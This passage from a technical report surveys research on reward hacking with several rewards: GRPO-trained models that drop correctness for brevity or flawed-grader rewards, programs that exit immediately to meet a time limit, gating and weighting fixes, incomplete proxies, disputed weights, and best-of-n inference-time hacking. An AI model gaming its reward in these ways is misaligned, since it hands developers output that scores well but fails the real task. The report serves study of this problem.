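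A more serious problem is that some rewards are easier to earn than others. Liu and colleagues trained models on maths problems with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness reward dropped. GDPO recovered more of the loss. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the model scored 29.8 percent before training, 23.1 percent after GRPO and 29.4 percent after GDPO.

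When they cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for a larger model, the number of responses over the length limit changed little. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers, a method called gating that they credit to earlier papers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

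### Why the easier reward wins

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, give a theory of this failure. They treat the aggregate as the proxy, so P(π) is now the expected aggregate score. The aggregate exhibits *multi-reward hacking* if, for every policy π_f that maximises P, there is some other policy π with

P(π_f) > P(π) and T(π_f) < T(π).

This is a hackable pair in which one of the two policies must maximise the proxy, here the aggregate score. If some policy maximises the true reward, the definition means that no policy maximises both the aggregate score and the true reward. Like hackability, it describes the score, not a trained model, and any loss of true reward counts, however small.

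Their model has a *primary* reward, such as correctness, and an *auxiliary* reward, such as brevity. The policy chooses between two useful actions and a third that earns nothing. The auxiliary action always earns the auxiliary reward, and it also earns the primary reward with probability η, which they call *compatibility*. The primary action earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, the *primary success rate*, or else nothing. When η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, the results are:

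| | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither | Expected sum | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary action | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Primary action | 10% | 81% | 0% | 9% | 1.01 | 0.83 |

The true reward here gives a weight of 0.9 to the primary reward and 0.1 to the auxiliary one. The sum gives them equal credit, so all that separates the actions is how reliably they earn something. A brief guess always earns a point for brevity, while an attempt to solve the problem sometimes earns nothing. For any *symmetric* rule, meaning one that gives the same result if the rewards swap places, the auxiliary action leads by

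(1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × (the extra score for earning one reward instead of none).

In this case that is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then drives the policy towards always taking the auxiliary action, whatever the starting policy. The proof covers symmetric rules that never lower the score for an extra reward and that give a higher score for one reward than for none, provided that η and ρ are both below 1. It applies to the average update, ignoring the randomness of real samples, and covers only long-run behaviour. In one calculation, the policy began by taking the primary action 45 percent of the time, the auxiliary action 5 percent and the useless one 50 percent. At first the primary action became more common and the true reward rose, so a developer watching the early part of the run would have seen nothing wrong. Then the auxiliary action displaced it, reaching 99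 percent after about 10,000 updates.

Whether the result counts as hacking depends on the true reward. If the true reward gives weight w_P to the primary reward and w_A to the auxiliary one, hacking occurs only when ρ × w_P is greater than w_A. In the example, ρ × w_P is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, well above the w_A of 0.1. But on a question so hard that ρ is only 0.1, the product is 0.09, and the auxiliary action is the better choice under the designers' weights.

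The primary reward can be easier than the auxiliary one. *SAW* (2026) trained a model to use software tools with equal weights on correctness and format, and correctness levelled off quickly while format was still changing. The theory predicts that a symmetric rule favours whichever reward is more reliable, which could be the primary one.

### What happened in training

To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained several models on mathematics and programming. Correctness was always the primary reward. In the *brevity* setting, the auxiliary reward went to any response under 200 tokens. In the *negative-answer* setting, which imitates a flawed grader, the auxiliary reward went to any final answer below zero, although the correct answer was negative for only about 5 percent of the questions.

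The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on questions held back from training. Pass@4 is the probability that at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: mean length in tokens | Negative-answer: pass@4 | Negative-answer: share below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
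| Sum with equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 91.9% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
| Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

In the brevity setting, every rule except gating produced a model that gave answers with no working. A smaller model trained on the sum gave 1 as the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, but the remainder is 4. Qwen3-4B did hardly better with four attempts (a pass@4 of 0.220) than with one (an accuracy of 0.207), which suggests that it mostly repeated the same guess. It could have done better within the limit, since some questions have short correct solutions.

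The programming tests used problems that Qwen3-4B could often solve before training, with a pass@4 of 0.459. Training on correctness alone raised this to 0.593. When Li and colleagues added a reward for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, training on the sum of the two rewards produced faster programs but reduced pass@4 to 0.350. When they set the limit at 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet, most of the model's programs exited immediately and pass@4 fell to 0.108. With gating, pass@4 was 0.595 under the 60-millisecond limit and 0.585 under the 3-millisecond limit.

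Larger models and another model family failed too, though not in every setting. In the negative-answer setting, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the sum matched the accuracy of one trained on correctness alone for most of the run, but then its accuracy collapsed to 0.044. With the brevity reward, its accuracy fell early, partly recovered and then fluctuated, ending at 0.579 compared with 0.708 for correctness alone. Some Llama models kept an accuracy of 0.55 to 0.62 under a brevity reward because they learned to fit their reasoning into 128 tokens.

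### How weights, minimums and constraints fail

GRPO can cancel the effect of giving the auxiliary reward a smaller weight. Suppose that all eight responses to a hard question are wrong and two of them are brief. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the brief responses score 0.1 and the others 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the brief responses an advantage of 1.73, which would be the same if the brevity weight were 0.5 or 0.001. The weight matters only when at least one response in the group receives the primary reward.

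This is why the safe weight depends on how hard the questions are. Li and colleagues calculated this weight for incompatible rewards, where no response can earn both. At a primary success rate of 0.9, any auxiliary weight below the primary weight was safe. At 0.2 or lower, the model took the auxiliary action even when the auxiliary weight was a thousandth of the primary one. A real training set mixes easy and hard questions, so no single weight is safe for all of them. In practice, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 protected Qwen3-4B in the negative-answer setting but not a smaller Qwen model, which gave negative answers 99.9 percent of the time. Dr. GRPO avoids this particular problem because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the theory, it chooses the primary action whenever the ratio of auxiliary to primary weight is below ρ.

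Because the minimum rule gives no reward for brevity alone, the proof doesn't cover it. In the brevity setting, the rule also gave no reward for a correct answer reached through long reasoning, while a lucky guess earned the full reward. In the negative-answer setting, the model could earn a reward on only about 5 percent of the questions.

Moskovitz and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied overoptimisation in composite reward models, which add up the scores of several simpler ones. They used constraints that changed the weights during training, aiming to keep each component within the range where it was still a useful guide. Li and colleagues adapted the method to require brief (or negative) answers at least half the time. Once the model exceeded that rate, the weight on this auxiliary reward fell to zero within about twenty steps,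 and training continued on correctness alone. The model still didn't recover, presumably because it had stopped producing the longer solutions that would have earned more. This is weak evidence against the original method, because Li and colleagues set a minimum rate for the auxiliary reward rather than a limit on how far to push it.

A KL penalty for moving away from the base policy didn't help either. When Li and colleagues added a weak penalty to the sum, the models collapsed anyway. With a penalty a hundred times stronger, the models hardly learned anything.

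### Gating by a trusted reward

Li and colleagues call their own rule *trust-anchored gating*. With one auxiliary reward R_A, a primary reward R_P and a positive weight λ, the score is

R_P × (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ).

A wrong answer always scores 0. If λ is 1, a correct long answer scores 0.5 and a correct brief one scores 1. In the example with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the auxiliary action now has an expected score of 0.10 and the primary action 0.505. GRPO then provably converges to the primary action from any starting point, provided ρ is above zero and η is below 1.

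In the brevity setting, gating lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@4 from 0.634 to 0.581 but made its responses 44 percent shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone. The Llama models lost more accuracy. Their accuracy on a single attempt was 0.766 after training on correctness alone, but 0.657 and 0.627 with gating.

To use the rule, someone has to choose the primary reward, the *anchor*. Li and colleagues automate the choice by training a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and picking the reward whose copy moves least from the base policy. They measure this by KL divergence on text written by the trained copy. Shortcuts are usually things the base policy almost never does, so a copy that has learned one should show a large divergence. In the maths settings, the copies trained on the auxiliary reward moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as those trained on correctness,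 so the method always chose correctness.

That success doesn't prove the method would find the right anchor elsewhere. If the base policy already earns some reward on almost every response, training on that reward will barely change the policy, and the method could choose it as the anchor even though it gives no useful guidance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the policy doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward. Gating also makes all credit depend on the anchor, so it offers no protection if the model learns to cheat the correctness check.

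All the auxiliary rewards in these experiments were artificial, and some were deliberately absurd. Each experiment also had one reward that clearly mattered most. The results show that the failure can occur, but not how often it occurs with the rewards developers use.

### Does MO-GRPO prevent hacking?

Ichihara and colleagues write that MO-GRPO consistently avoids reward hacking, but Li and colleagues found that it collapsed in all their main settings. In the negative-answer setting, Qwen3-4B did worse with MO-GRPO than with a plain sum of the rewards.

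The two teams tested different problems. In the translation experiments, both rewards were supposed to matter but one varied more than the other, which normalisation corrects. In the later experiments, the rewards were all 0 or 1, but one was much easier to get, and giving both equal influence was the wrong goal. Ichihara and colleagues had already warned that equal weights can be a problem if one objective matters more, for example safety compared with style.

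Normalisation can even make the problem worse. In a group with six correct long answers, one wrong long answer and one wrong brief answer, the plain sum gives the brief answer and each correct answer an advantage of 0.38. MO-GRPO gives the brief answer 0.91 and each correct answer 0.20. Only one answer was brief, so the brevity reward has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it magnifies that reward.

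This effect weakens when more responses can earn both rewards. The proof that the auxiliary action wins does not cover MO-GRPO, so Li and colleagues calculated its behaviour numerically. At a primary success rate of 0.9 and a group size of eight, MO-GRPO could shift a policy from almost always taking the primary action to taking the auxiliary one only if compatibility was below 0.18. At a compatibility of 0.2, MO-GRPO led to the primary action from one starting point and the auxiliary action from another, while GRPO still led to the auxiliary action. Differences in compatibility may explain why GDPO did reasonably well with a limit of 4,000 tokens, which leaves room for many correct solutions, while MO-GRPO failed with a limit of 200. None of these papers tested this explanation by running both methods on the same rewards with a range of limits.

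### Applying the definitions to an aggregate

Skalse and colleagues' definition still works if the aggregation rule is fixed, because a sum, a minimum or a gated score is just another proxy reward. The plain sum is hackable in the brevity setting when the sum is the proxy and accuracy on a single attempt is the true reward. The Qwen3-4B model trained on the sum has an expected proxy reward of 1.21 and a true reward of 0.21, while the model trained with gating has 1.14 and 0.44. Switching from the gated model to the sum-trained model therefore raises the proxy reward slightly but more than halves the true reward.

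The definition is harder to apply to MO-GRPO and GDPO. Their score for a response depends on the rest of the group, which changes as the policy changes, so there is no fixed reward function to treat as the proxy. The constraint rule has a similar problem because its weights change during training. An evaluator can still choose a fixed score, such as the plain sum, and check whether it rose while the true reward fell, but the training algorithm did not optimise that score.

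The late collapse of the 30-billion-parameter model would meet Opryshko and colleagues' definition if someone had saved checkpoints before and after it and the summed reward rose between them.

More surprisingly, the Qwen3-4B model trained on the sum in the brevity setting is not hacked by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. With pass@4 standing in for the true reward, it scores 0.220, nearly three times the base model's 0.076, although training on correctness alone would have given 0.634. Pass@4 is not strictly an expected reward for one response, but single-attempt accuracy leads to the same conclusion, at 0.207 compared with 0.049. The sum also qualifies as a reasonable proxy, since the base model's success rates imply that its correlation with correctness is about 0.91.

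The base model may have done so badly mainly because it ran out of space. Its responses averaged 497 tokens against a limit of 512, so many probably ended before giving an answer. Almost any training that made it answer sooner would have raised its score. The model trained on correctness alone is a fairer comparison, because it shows the effect of adding the other reward. On that model's responses, the sum and correctness still have a correlation of about 0.80, yet the model trained on the sum scores far lower on correctness. With the correctness-only model in place of the base policy, the result meets the same definition of reward hacking.

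No such substitution is needed where the base model was already competent or the auxiliary reward was badly flawed. The sum lowered Qwen3-4B from the base policy's 0.076 to 0.041 in the negative-answer setting, and from 0.459 to 0.350 with the 60-millisecond reward. The translation results are similarly mixed. Ordinary GRPO reduced accuracy in all three models, but if the judge's preference is treated as the true reward, only the Llama model ended up worse than it started.

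These verdicts depend on what counts as the true reward. Suppose the developers only value correct answers that are also brief. In the brevity setting, Qwen3-4B gives a correct, brief answer 11.8 percent of the time after training on correctness alone, 20.7 percent after training on the sum and 33.2 percent with gating. By that standard, the bare guesses are better than the careful solutions, and adding the brevity reward did no harm. The sum and the true reward are still a hackable pair, because the gated model scores lower on the sum but higher on the true reward. But whether the model trained on the sum is better or worse than the correctness-only model depends on how much a correct long answer is worth, which can't be determined from the rewards themselves.

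## When a goal is left out or the goals have no agreed weights

Developers can settle how much a correct long answer is worth by deciding what they want. Cases are harder to settle when the proxy leaves out something people care about or when the people judging the result disagree about what matters most.

### A proxy that covers only some of the goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by a list of attributes, each a number that people would like to be higher. The true reward U rises with every attribute, but the proxy rises with only some of them and leaves out the rest. A cost function C represents limited resources. It also rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute has a lower limit. The AI system changes the world gradually and eventually pushes the proxy as high as possible.

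If the world settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores will be at its lower limit. If one were above its limit, the system could lower it a little more and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This is worse than the neglected kitchen in Skalse and colleagues' example, where cleaning the other rooms didn't make the kitchen any worse.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true reward is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. With invented starting values, optimisation might go like this:

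| State | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true reward rises at first, then falls below its starting value. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's calculation, this happened whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

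### When the loss has no limit

The true reward in this example falls no lower than 14.1, because negative values also add to the sum of squares. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem describes when the loss can be unlimited. It requires that, for any level u, the possible states with a true reward of at least u form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction gives a result that is either impossible or worse than u. The true reward will then eventually fall below any level, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some u, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

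Diminishing returns can make the set compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is how much the true reward gains per unit of resources spent on attribute i. Compactness follows if three things hold:

- each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows, and tends to zero
- U and C are both sums with a separate term for each attribute
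- the cost of an extra unit of any attribute never falls below some fixed positive amount.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example in which people value happiness x and beauty y equally, so the true reward is U = x + y, and resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. In the best state, x and y are both about 3.32 and U is about 6.64. If the proxy is happiness alone, the system lowers beauty to raise happiness, but happiness can never exceed about 4.32. The final true reward is about 4.25 if the lower limit on beauty is 0, about −5.7 if it is −10, and about −95.7 if it is −100.

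Neth uses the example to criticise the theorem. With the limit at 0, a world that starts at (3, 3) falls from a true reward of 6 to 4.25, but one that starts at (2, 2) improves from 4 to 4.25. So you can't tell from compactness alone whether optimising the proxy will do harm. It also excludes every true reward that has a minimum, although a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

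He suggests a different condition, *Actual Balance*. Some ignored attribute must start above its lower limit, and every possible state with that attribute at its lower limit must be worse than the starting state. When this holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This is also Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold if the starting state results from the base policy. The world that starts at (3, 3) meets the condition, but the one that starts at (2, 2) does not. An evaluator may find Actual Balance easier to apply than compactness, because it only requires judging whether the complete loss of something unmeasured would outweigh any possible gain in the score. Like the original theorem, it does not show how soon the harm will occur.

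Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell distinguish *side effects*, which occur when designers leave out something important, from reward hacking, which exploits loopholes in the reward. Under the formal definitions, the loss of an omitted goal also counts as reward hacking, as long as the true reward includes that goal. In practice, the evaluator may leave out the same goals as the designers. If the gold judge's rubric also omits diversity and well-being, the recommender will seem to improve at every step.

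### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider what happens if a person can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the system off. In the worst case, the system might raise revenue by a tiny amount while destroying a great deal of well-being, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an ignored attribute only as far as needed to raise the proxy. They also assume that U and C are smooth, with U concave and C convex.

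The person should then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. For small changes, anything that increases the proxy also increases true reward, because the system moves resources away from attributes where they do less good.

In the recommender example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is the right one. At the midway state, all four sensitivities are 0.1. If the system continues until revenue and engagement quality reach 6 and the other two have fallen to 3.7, the sensitivities are 0.08 and 0.13. By then the designers should have changed the proxy to diversity and well-being.

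The guarantee holds only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it. It also stops holding once the most sensitive ignored attribute is only as sensitive as the least sensitive one in the proxy, which can happen before the world reaches its best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method for reliably reaching the best state requires a system that also keeps every ignored attribute constant. The person then repeatedly has the system trade the least sensitive attribute for the most sensitive one.

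Neth objects that designers use a proxy because they can't measure everything they care about. To find the most sensitive attributes, they would have to measure every attribute and know how the true reward responds to it. He considers the less demanding strategy of stopping optimisation when things get worse and looking for a better proxy. But people may not notice the decline, since the effects can be delayed or have other causes. Still, the theory explains how a proxy that used to work can start doing harm even though nobody has changed it.

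### Pareto dominance

Even a proxy that includes every goal can give them the wrong weights. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and whose goals are to serve many meals and satisfy customers. One outcome *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of possible outcomes that no other possible outcome dominates. On the frontier, the restaurant can serve more meals only by making customers less satisfied.

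Any proxy that rises with both goals will push the agent to the frontier, but the weights determine where on the frontier it ends up. Cross and colleagues prove that if the possible outcomes are bounded and people value some frontier outcome at η or less, then some proxy that rises with every goal will bring the true reward down to η or below. If no frontier outcome is that bad, no such proxy exists. One proxy for the restaurant would sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible. The theorem doesn't cover how likely training is to produce such a proxy.

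Cross and colleagues assume that people have a definite true reward, which ranks the outcomes on the frontier. People who have not agreed on weights may be able to compare outcomes only by Pareto dominance, which cannot rank two outcomes on the frontier. Neth's condition allows some pairs of states to go unranked, but Pareto dominance alone can never satisfy it. Lowering an ignored attribute always frees resources to raise a mentioned one, so some state with the ignored attribute at its limit will be better than the start in at least one respect.

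### Goals that no single reward can express

It might seem that designers could always write their goals as one complicated reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that they often can't. A *Markovian* reward depends only on the current state and action, like the rewards in the formal definitions of reward hacking. If some Markovian reward ranks all policies in the same order as a combination of goals does, then a weighted sum of the goals' rewards gives that order too. This rules out several natural ways of combining goals, except in special cases where only one goal matters:

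- putting safety first and using helpfulness only to break ties
- judging a policy by whichever goal it serves worst
- maximising helpfulness as long as safety stays above a threshold.

The reason is again that expected reward is linear in a policy's visit counts. Suppose one policy scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another scores 0 and 10. A mixture that follows each policy on half its runs scores 5 on both goals. If we judge policies by their worst score, each original policy gets 0 and the mixture gets 5. But a single reward that gives the two original policies the same expected value must give the mixture that value too.

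Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly, not just the best one. If designers only wanted one particular deterministic policy to be optimal, they could always find a reward for it. But in complex environments, training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters.

Hackable pairs and hacking updates can still be defined for such goals, because a ranking of policies can replace the expected true reward T. The proof that almost every proxy is hackable assumes that T is linear, so it would no longer apply. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is harder to adapt, because a rule such as "average safety must be at least 4" doesn't give each action a true reward to correlate with the proxy.

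All these definitions fail if people agree on nothing beyond Pareto dominance. Skalse and Abate assume that the combined objective can compare any two policies. If it can't, the condition T(π′) < T(π) is neither true nor false for many pairs.

### When people disagree

Developers who train on human feedback may never choose weights, in which case the training method combines people's judgments in a way nobody chose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a person's judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is or which goal they had in mind.

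They prove that, given unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the usual way of training a reward model from comparisons ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer a response to another one. This ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context affects all responses in much the same way, but otherwise the two can differ.

In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to university, and most of its users have high incomes. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for university. Suppose that 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and 20 percent gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 units, but four out of five comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the reward model learns to reward answers that omit it.

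More comparisons wouldn't help. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4, but every comparison would come out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They don't claim that average benefit is always the right criterion, since it could let a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

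They also trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half were about harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one, and how often it agreed with people about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

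| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score comes from a model trained to predict a range of scores for each response, and is a value near the bottom of that range. It penalises responses on which the two goals conflict. Using it roughly halved the preference for harmful responses, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But using a cautious score is also a way of weighting the goals, and someone has to decide whether to do so.

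Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should make such decisions openly, using *social choice theory*, the study of how to combine many people's preferences. Its best-known result, Arrow's theorem, is about rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Arrow proved that such a rule must be a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, if it meets two conditions: the group prefers A to B whenever everyone does, and the group's choice between A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.

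Other voting rules drop one of these requirements, usually the last, and they can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins by Borda count, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates C for having the fewest first choices and then compares the other two. B wins under ranked pairs, which is based on head-to-head majorities. These majorities form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by discarding the narrowest win, A's over B.

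If the options were three versions of a model, a reward model that followed Borda count would favour C, although only six voters rank it first and a majority prefer B to it. Moving from B to C would be an improvement under Borda count but a decline under the other two rules, so an evaluator can't say whether the change made the model worse until someone chooses a rule. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, similarly argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what drawbacks.

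### Two tests for disputed weights

There are two simple ways to extend the definitions to goals without agreed weights, both of them this report's own construction. Suppose people have agreed on a list of goals and a set of *admissible* weightings, each with weights that add up to 1, and a change of policy has raised the proxy reward.

- The *every-weighting test* counts the change as reward hacking if the weighted true reward falls under every admissible weighting.
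- The *some-weighting test* counts it as reward hacking if the weighted true reward falls under at least one of them.

For example, a model scores 5 on helpfulness, which has weight w in the true reward, and 5 on safety, which has weight 1 − w. A move to (8, 3) changes the true reward by 3w − 2(1 − w) = 5w − 2, which is a loss only if w is below 0.4. A move to (4, 4) lowers it by 1 under every weighting. The table includes two more moves and assumes that w can be any value strictly between 0 and 1.

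| New scores (helpfulness, safety) | Change in true reward | A loss when | Every-weighting test | Some-weighting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | −1 | always | Hacking | Hacking |
| (8, 3) | 5w − 2 | w < 0.4 | Not hacking | Hacking |
| (5.1, 0) | 5.1w − 5 | w < 0.98 | Not hacking | Hacking |
| (9, 4.9) | 4.1w − 0.1 | w < 0.02 | Not hacking | Hacking |

When all these weightings are admissible, the every-weighting test is the same as Pareto dominance, so it counts a change as hacking only if the old policy dominates the new one. A finding of hacking is then hard to dispute, but the test misses changes that destroy safety for a trivial gain in helpfulness, such as the move to (5.1, 0).

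This test can also miss a decline that happens in stages. Suppose training takes the model from (5, 5) to (8, 3) and then to (4, 4), and the proxy rises each time. The second step changes the true reward by 1 − 5w, a gain if w is below 0.2. Neither step counts as hacking, although together they leave the model worse on both goals. An evaluator who uses this test should therefore compare the final model with both the base policy and the previous checkpoint.

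The some-weighting test would catch both steps, but it counts any loss on any goal as hacking, however large the gain elsewhere. It would count the move to (9, 4.9) as hacking, though almost nobody would object to that move. If each admissible weighting belongs to a different person, the some-weighting test counts a change as hacking if even one person objects, while the every-weighting test does so only if nobody approves.

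Narrowing the range of allowed weights improves both tests. If people agree that helpfulness should have a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, both tests count the move to (5.1, 0) as hacking and neither counts the move to (9, 4.9). The tests still give different answers for the move to (8, 3), because people disagree about it. These limits depend on the scales, since marking safety out of 100 instead of 10 would change what a weight of 0.4 means.

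Neither test can detect the loss of a goal that isn't on the list. Both also use weighted sums, so they can't represent a fixed minimum for safety. If people require a safety score of at least 4, the move to (8, 3) is unacceptable however helpful the model becomes. An evaluator has to check that requirement separately.

A developer might reply that a trade-off nobody ruled out isn't hacking. If the designers never said how much safety they would give up for helpfulness, a model at (8, 3) hasn't departed from their intentions, because they had none on that point. People who dislike the result can fault the designers for not deciding. This is a good objection to the some-weighting test, which would let critics choose a weighting after seeing the result and then use it to accuse the model of hacking.

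The reply is much weaker for omitted goals. Nobody told the recommender not to sacrifice community well-being only because nobody thought to, and the designers would surely have objected if asked beforehand. When people state no preference, they may accept either outcome, or they may never have imagined one of them. Developers can reduce this ambiguity by recording the goals, admissible weightings and fixed minimums before training. The every-weighting test is then the better basis for an accusation of hacking. For a disputed change, it is more informative to report that the move to (8, 3) is a loss if helpfulness has a weight below 0.4 than to call the move hacked or not hacked.

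## When an answer is revised repeatedly against a judge

Most of the systems considered so far go wrong because training changes their weights. A model can also go wrong after training if developers let a judge choose among its answers or have the model rewrite an answer until the judge approves. The definitions compare one policy with another, so an evaluator first has to identify the policies in such a loop.

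### Choosing the best of n answers

Gao and colleagues used best-of-n sampling alongside reinforcement learning. This method keeps the highest-scoring of n independent answers from the base policy, and a larger n means stronger optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

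To see how the true reward depends on n, replace each answer's score with its percentile u, the share of the base policy's answers that score lower. The best of n answers has a percentile below x only if all n do, which happens with probability xⁿ. The winner's percentile therefore has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. If answers at percentile u have an average true reward of t(u), the expected true reward is

T(n) = ∫ t(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du,

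where u runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose that the true reward equals u up to 0.9, then falls in a straight line to 0 at the very top, because more and more of the top-scoring answers are ones that fool the proxy. This gives:

| n | Average percentile of the chosen answer | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
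| 64 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

Khalaf and colleagues say that *inference-time reward hacking* occurs when, past some level of optimisation, the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence from the base policy keep rising. They call the level where the true reward peaks the *hacking threshold*, which here is n = 4. Opryshko and colleagues would call the move from n = 4 to n = 8 a hacking update. If the base policy is a single draw, n = 8 is still acceptable by Laidlaw and colleagues' standard, but n = 16 is not.

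Khalaf and colleagues prove that as n grows, the expected true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The change may come at a peak, as in the table, or at a low point after which the reward rises. With some proxies the true reward never falls, so the theorem is weaker than their claim that reward hacking is inevitable for a broad class of such methods.

Even this milder claim needs a condition that the theorem leaves out. Suppose an answer has a true reward of 1 if its proxy-score percentile is between 0.4 and 0.8 or between 0.95 and 0.99, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward under best-of-n is then 0.56 at n = 3, 0.41 at n = 10, 0.54 at n = 40 and 0.05 at n = 300, so it changes direction three times as n grows. It is guaranteed to have a single peak if the true reward rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases. Without that condition,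 a developer who sees the true reward recover after a drop can't assume that it won't drop again.

Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest scores, where they reversed the relationship. They compared plain best-of-n with *soft best-of-n*, a more cautious rule that picks among the n answers at random but favours those with high scores. When only the top 5 percent were wrong, soft best-of-n did about 10 percent better from about n = 50. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on preferences from a gold judge, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong in some runs. With some of these proxies, the gold score showed the familiar rise and fall as optimisation increased. When a proxy was always at odds with the gold judge, it was best not to optimise at all. A developer needs true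 rewards for a sample of answers to find the right level of caution.

### How a refinement loop optimises

A refinement loop works on one answer instead of choosing among many:

1. An author model writes a first draft, or receives one from a person.
2. A judge scores the draft against a rubric and comments on its weaknesses.
3. The author model receives the draft, the score and the comments, and writes a new version.
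4. The judge scores the new version, and the loop continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the judge accepts the result.

The same model often writes the answer and judges it, with different instructions for each role. Each round adds information to the prompt about what earns a high score, which affects the model's output even though its weights stay the same.

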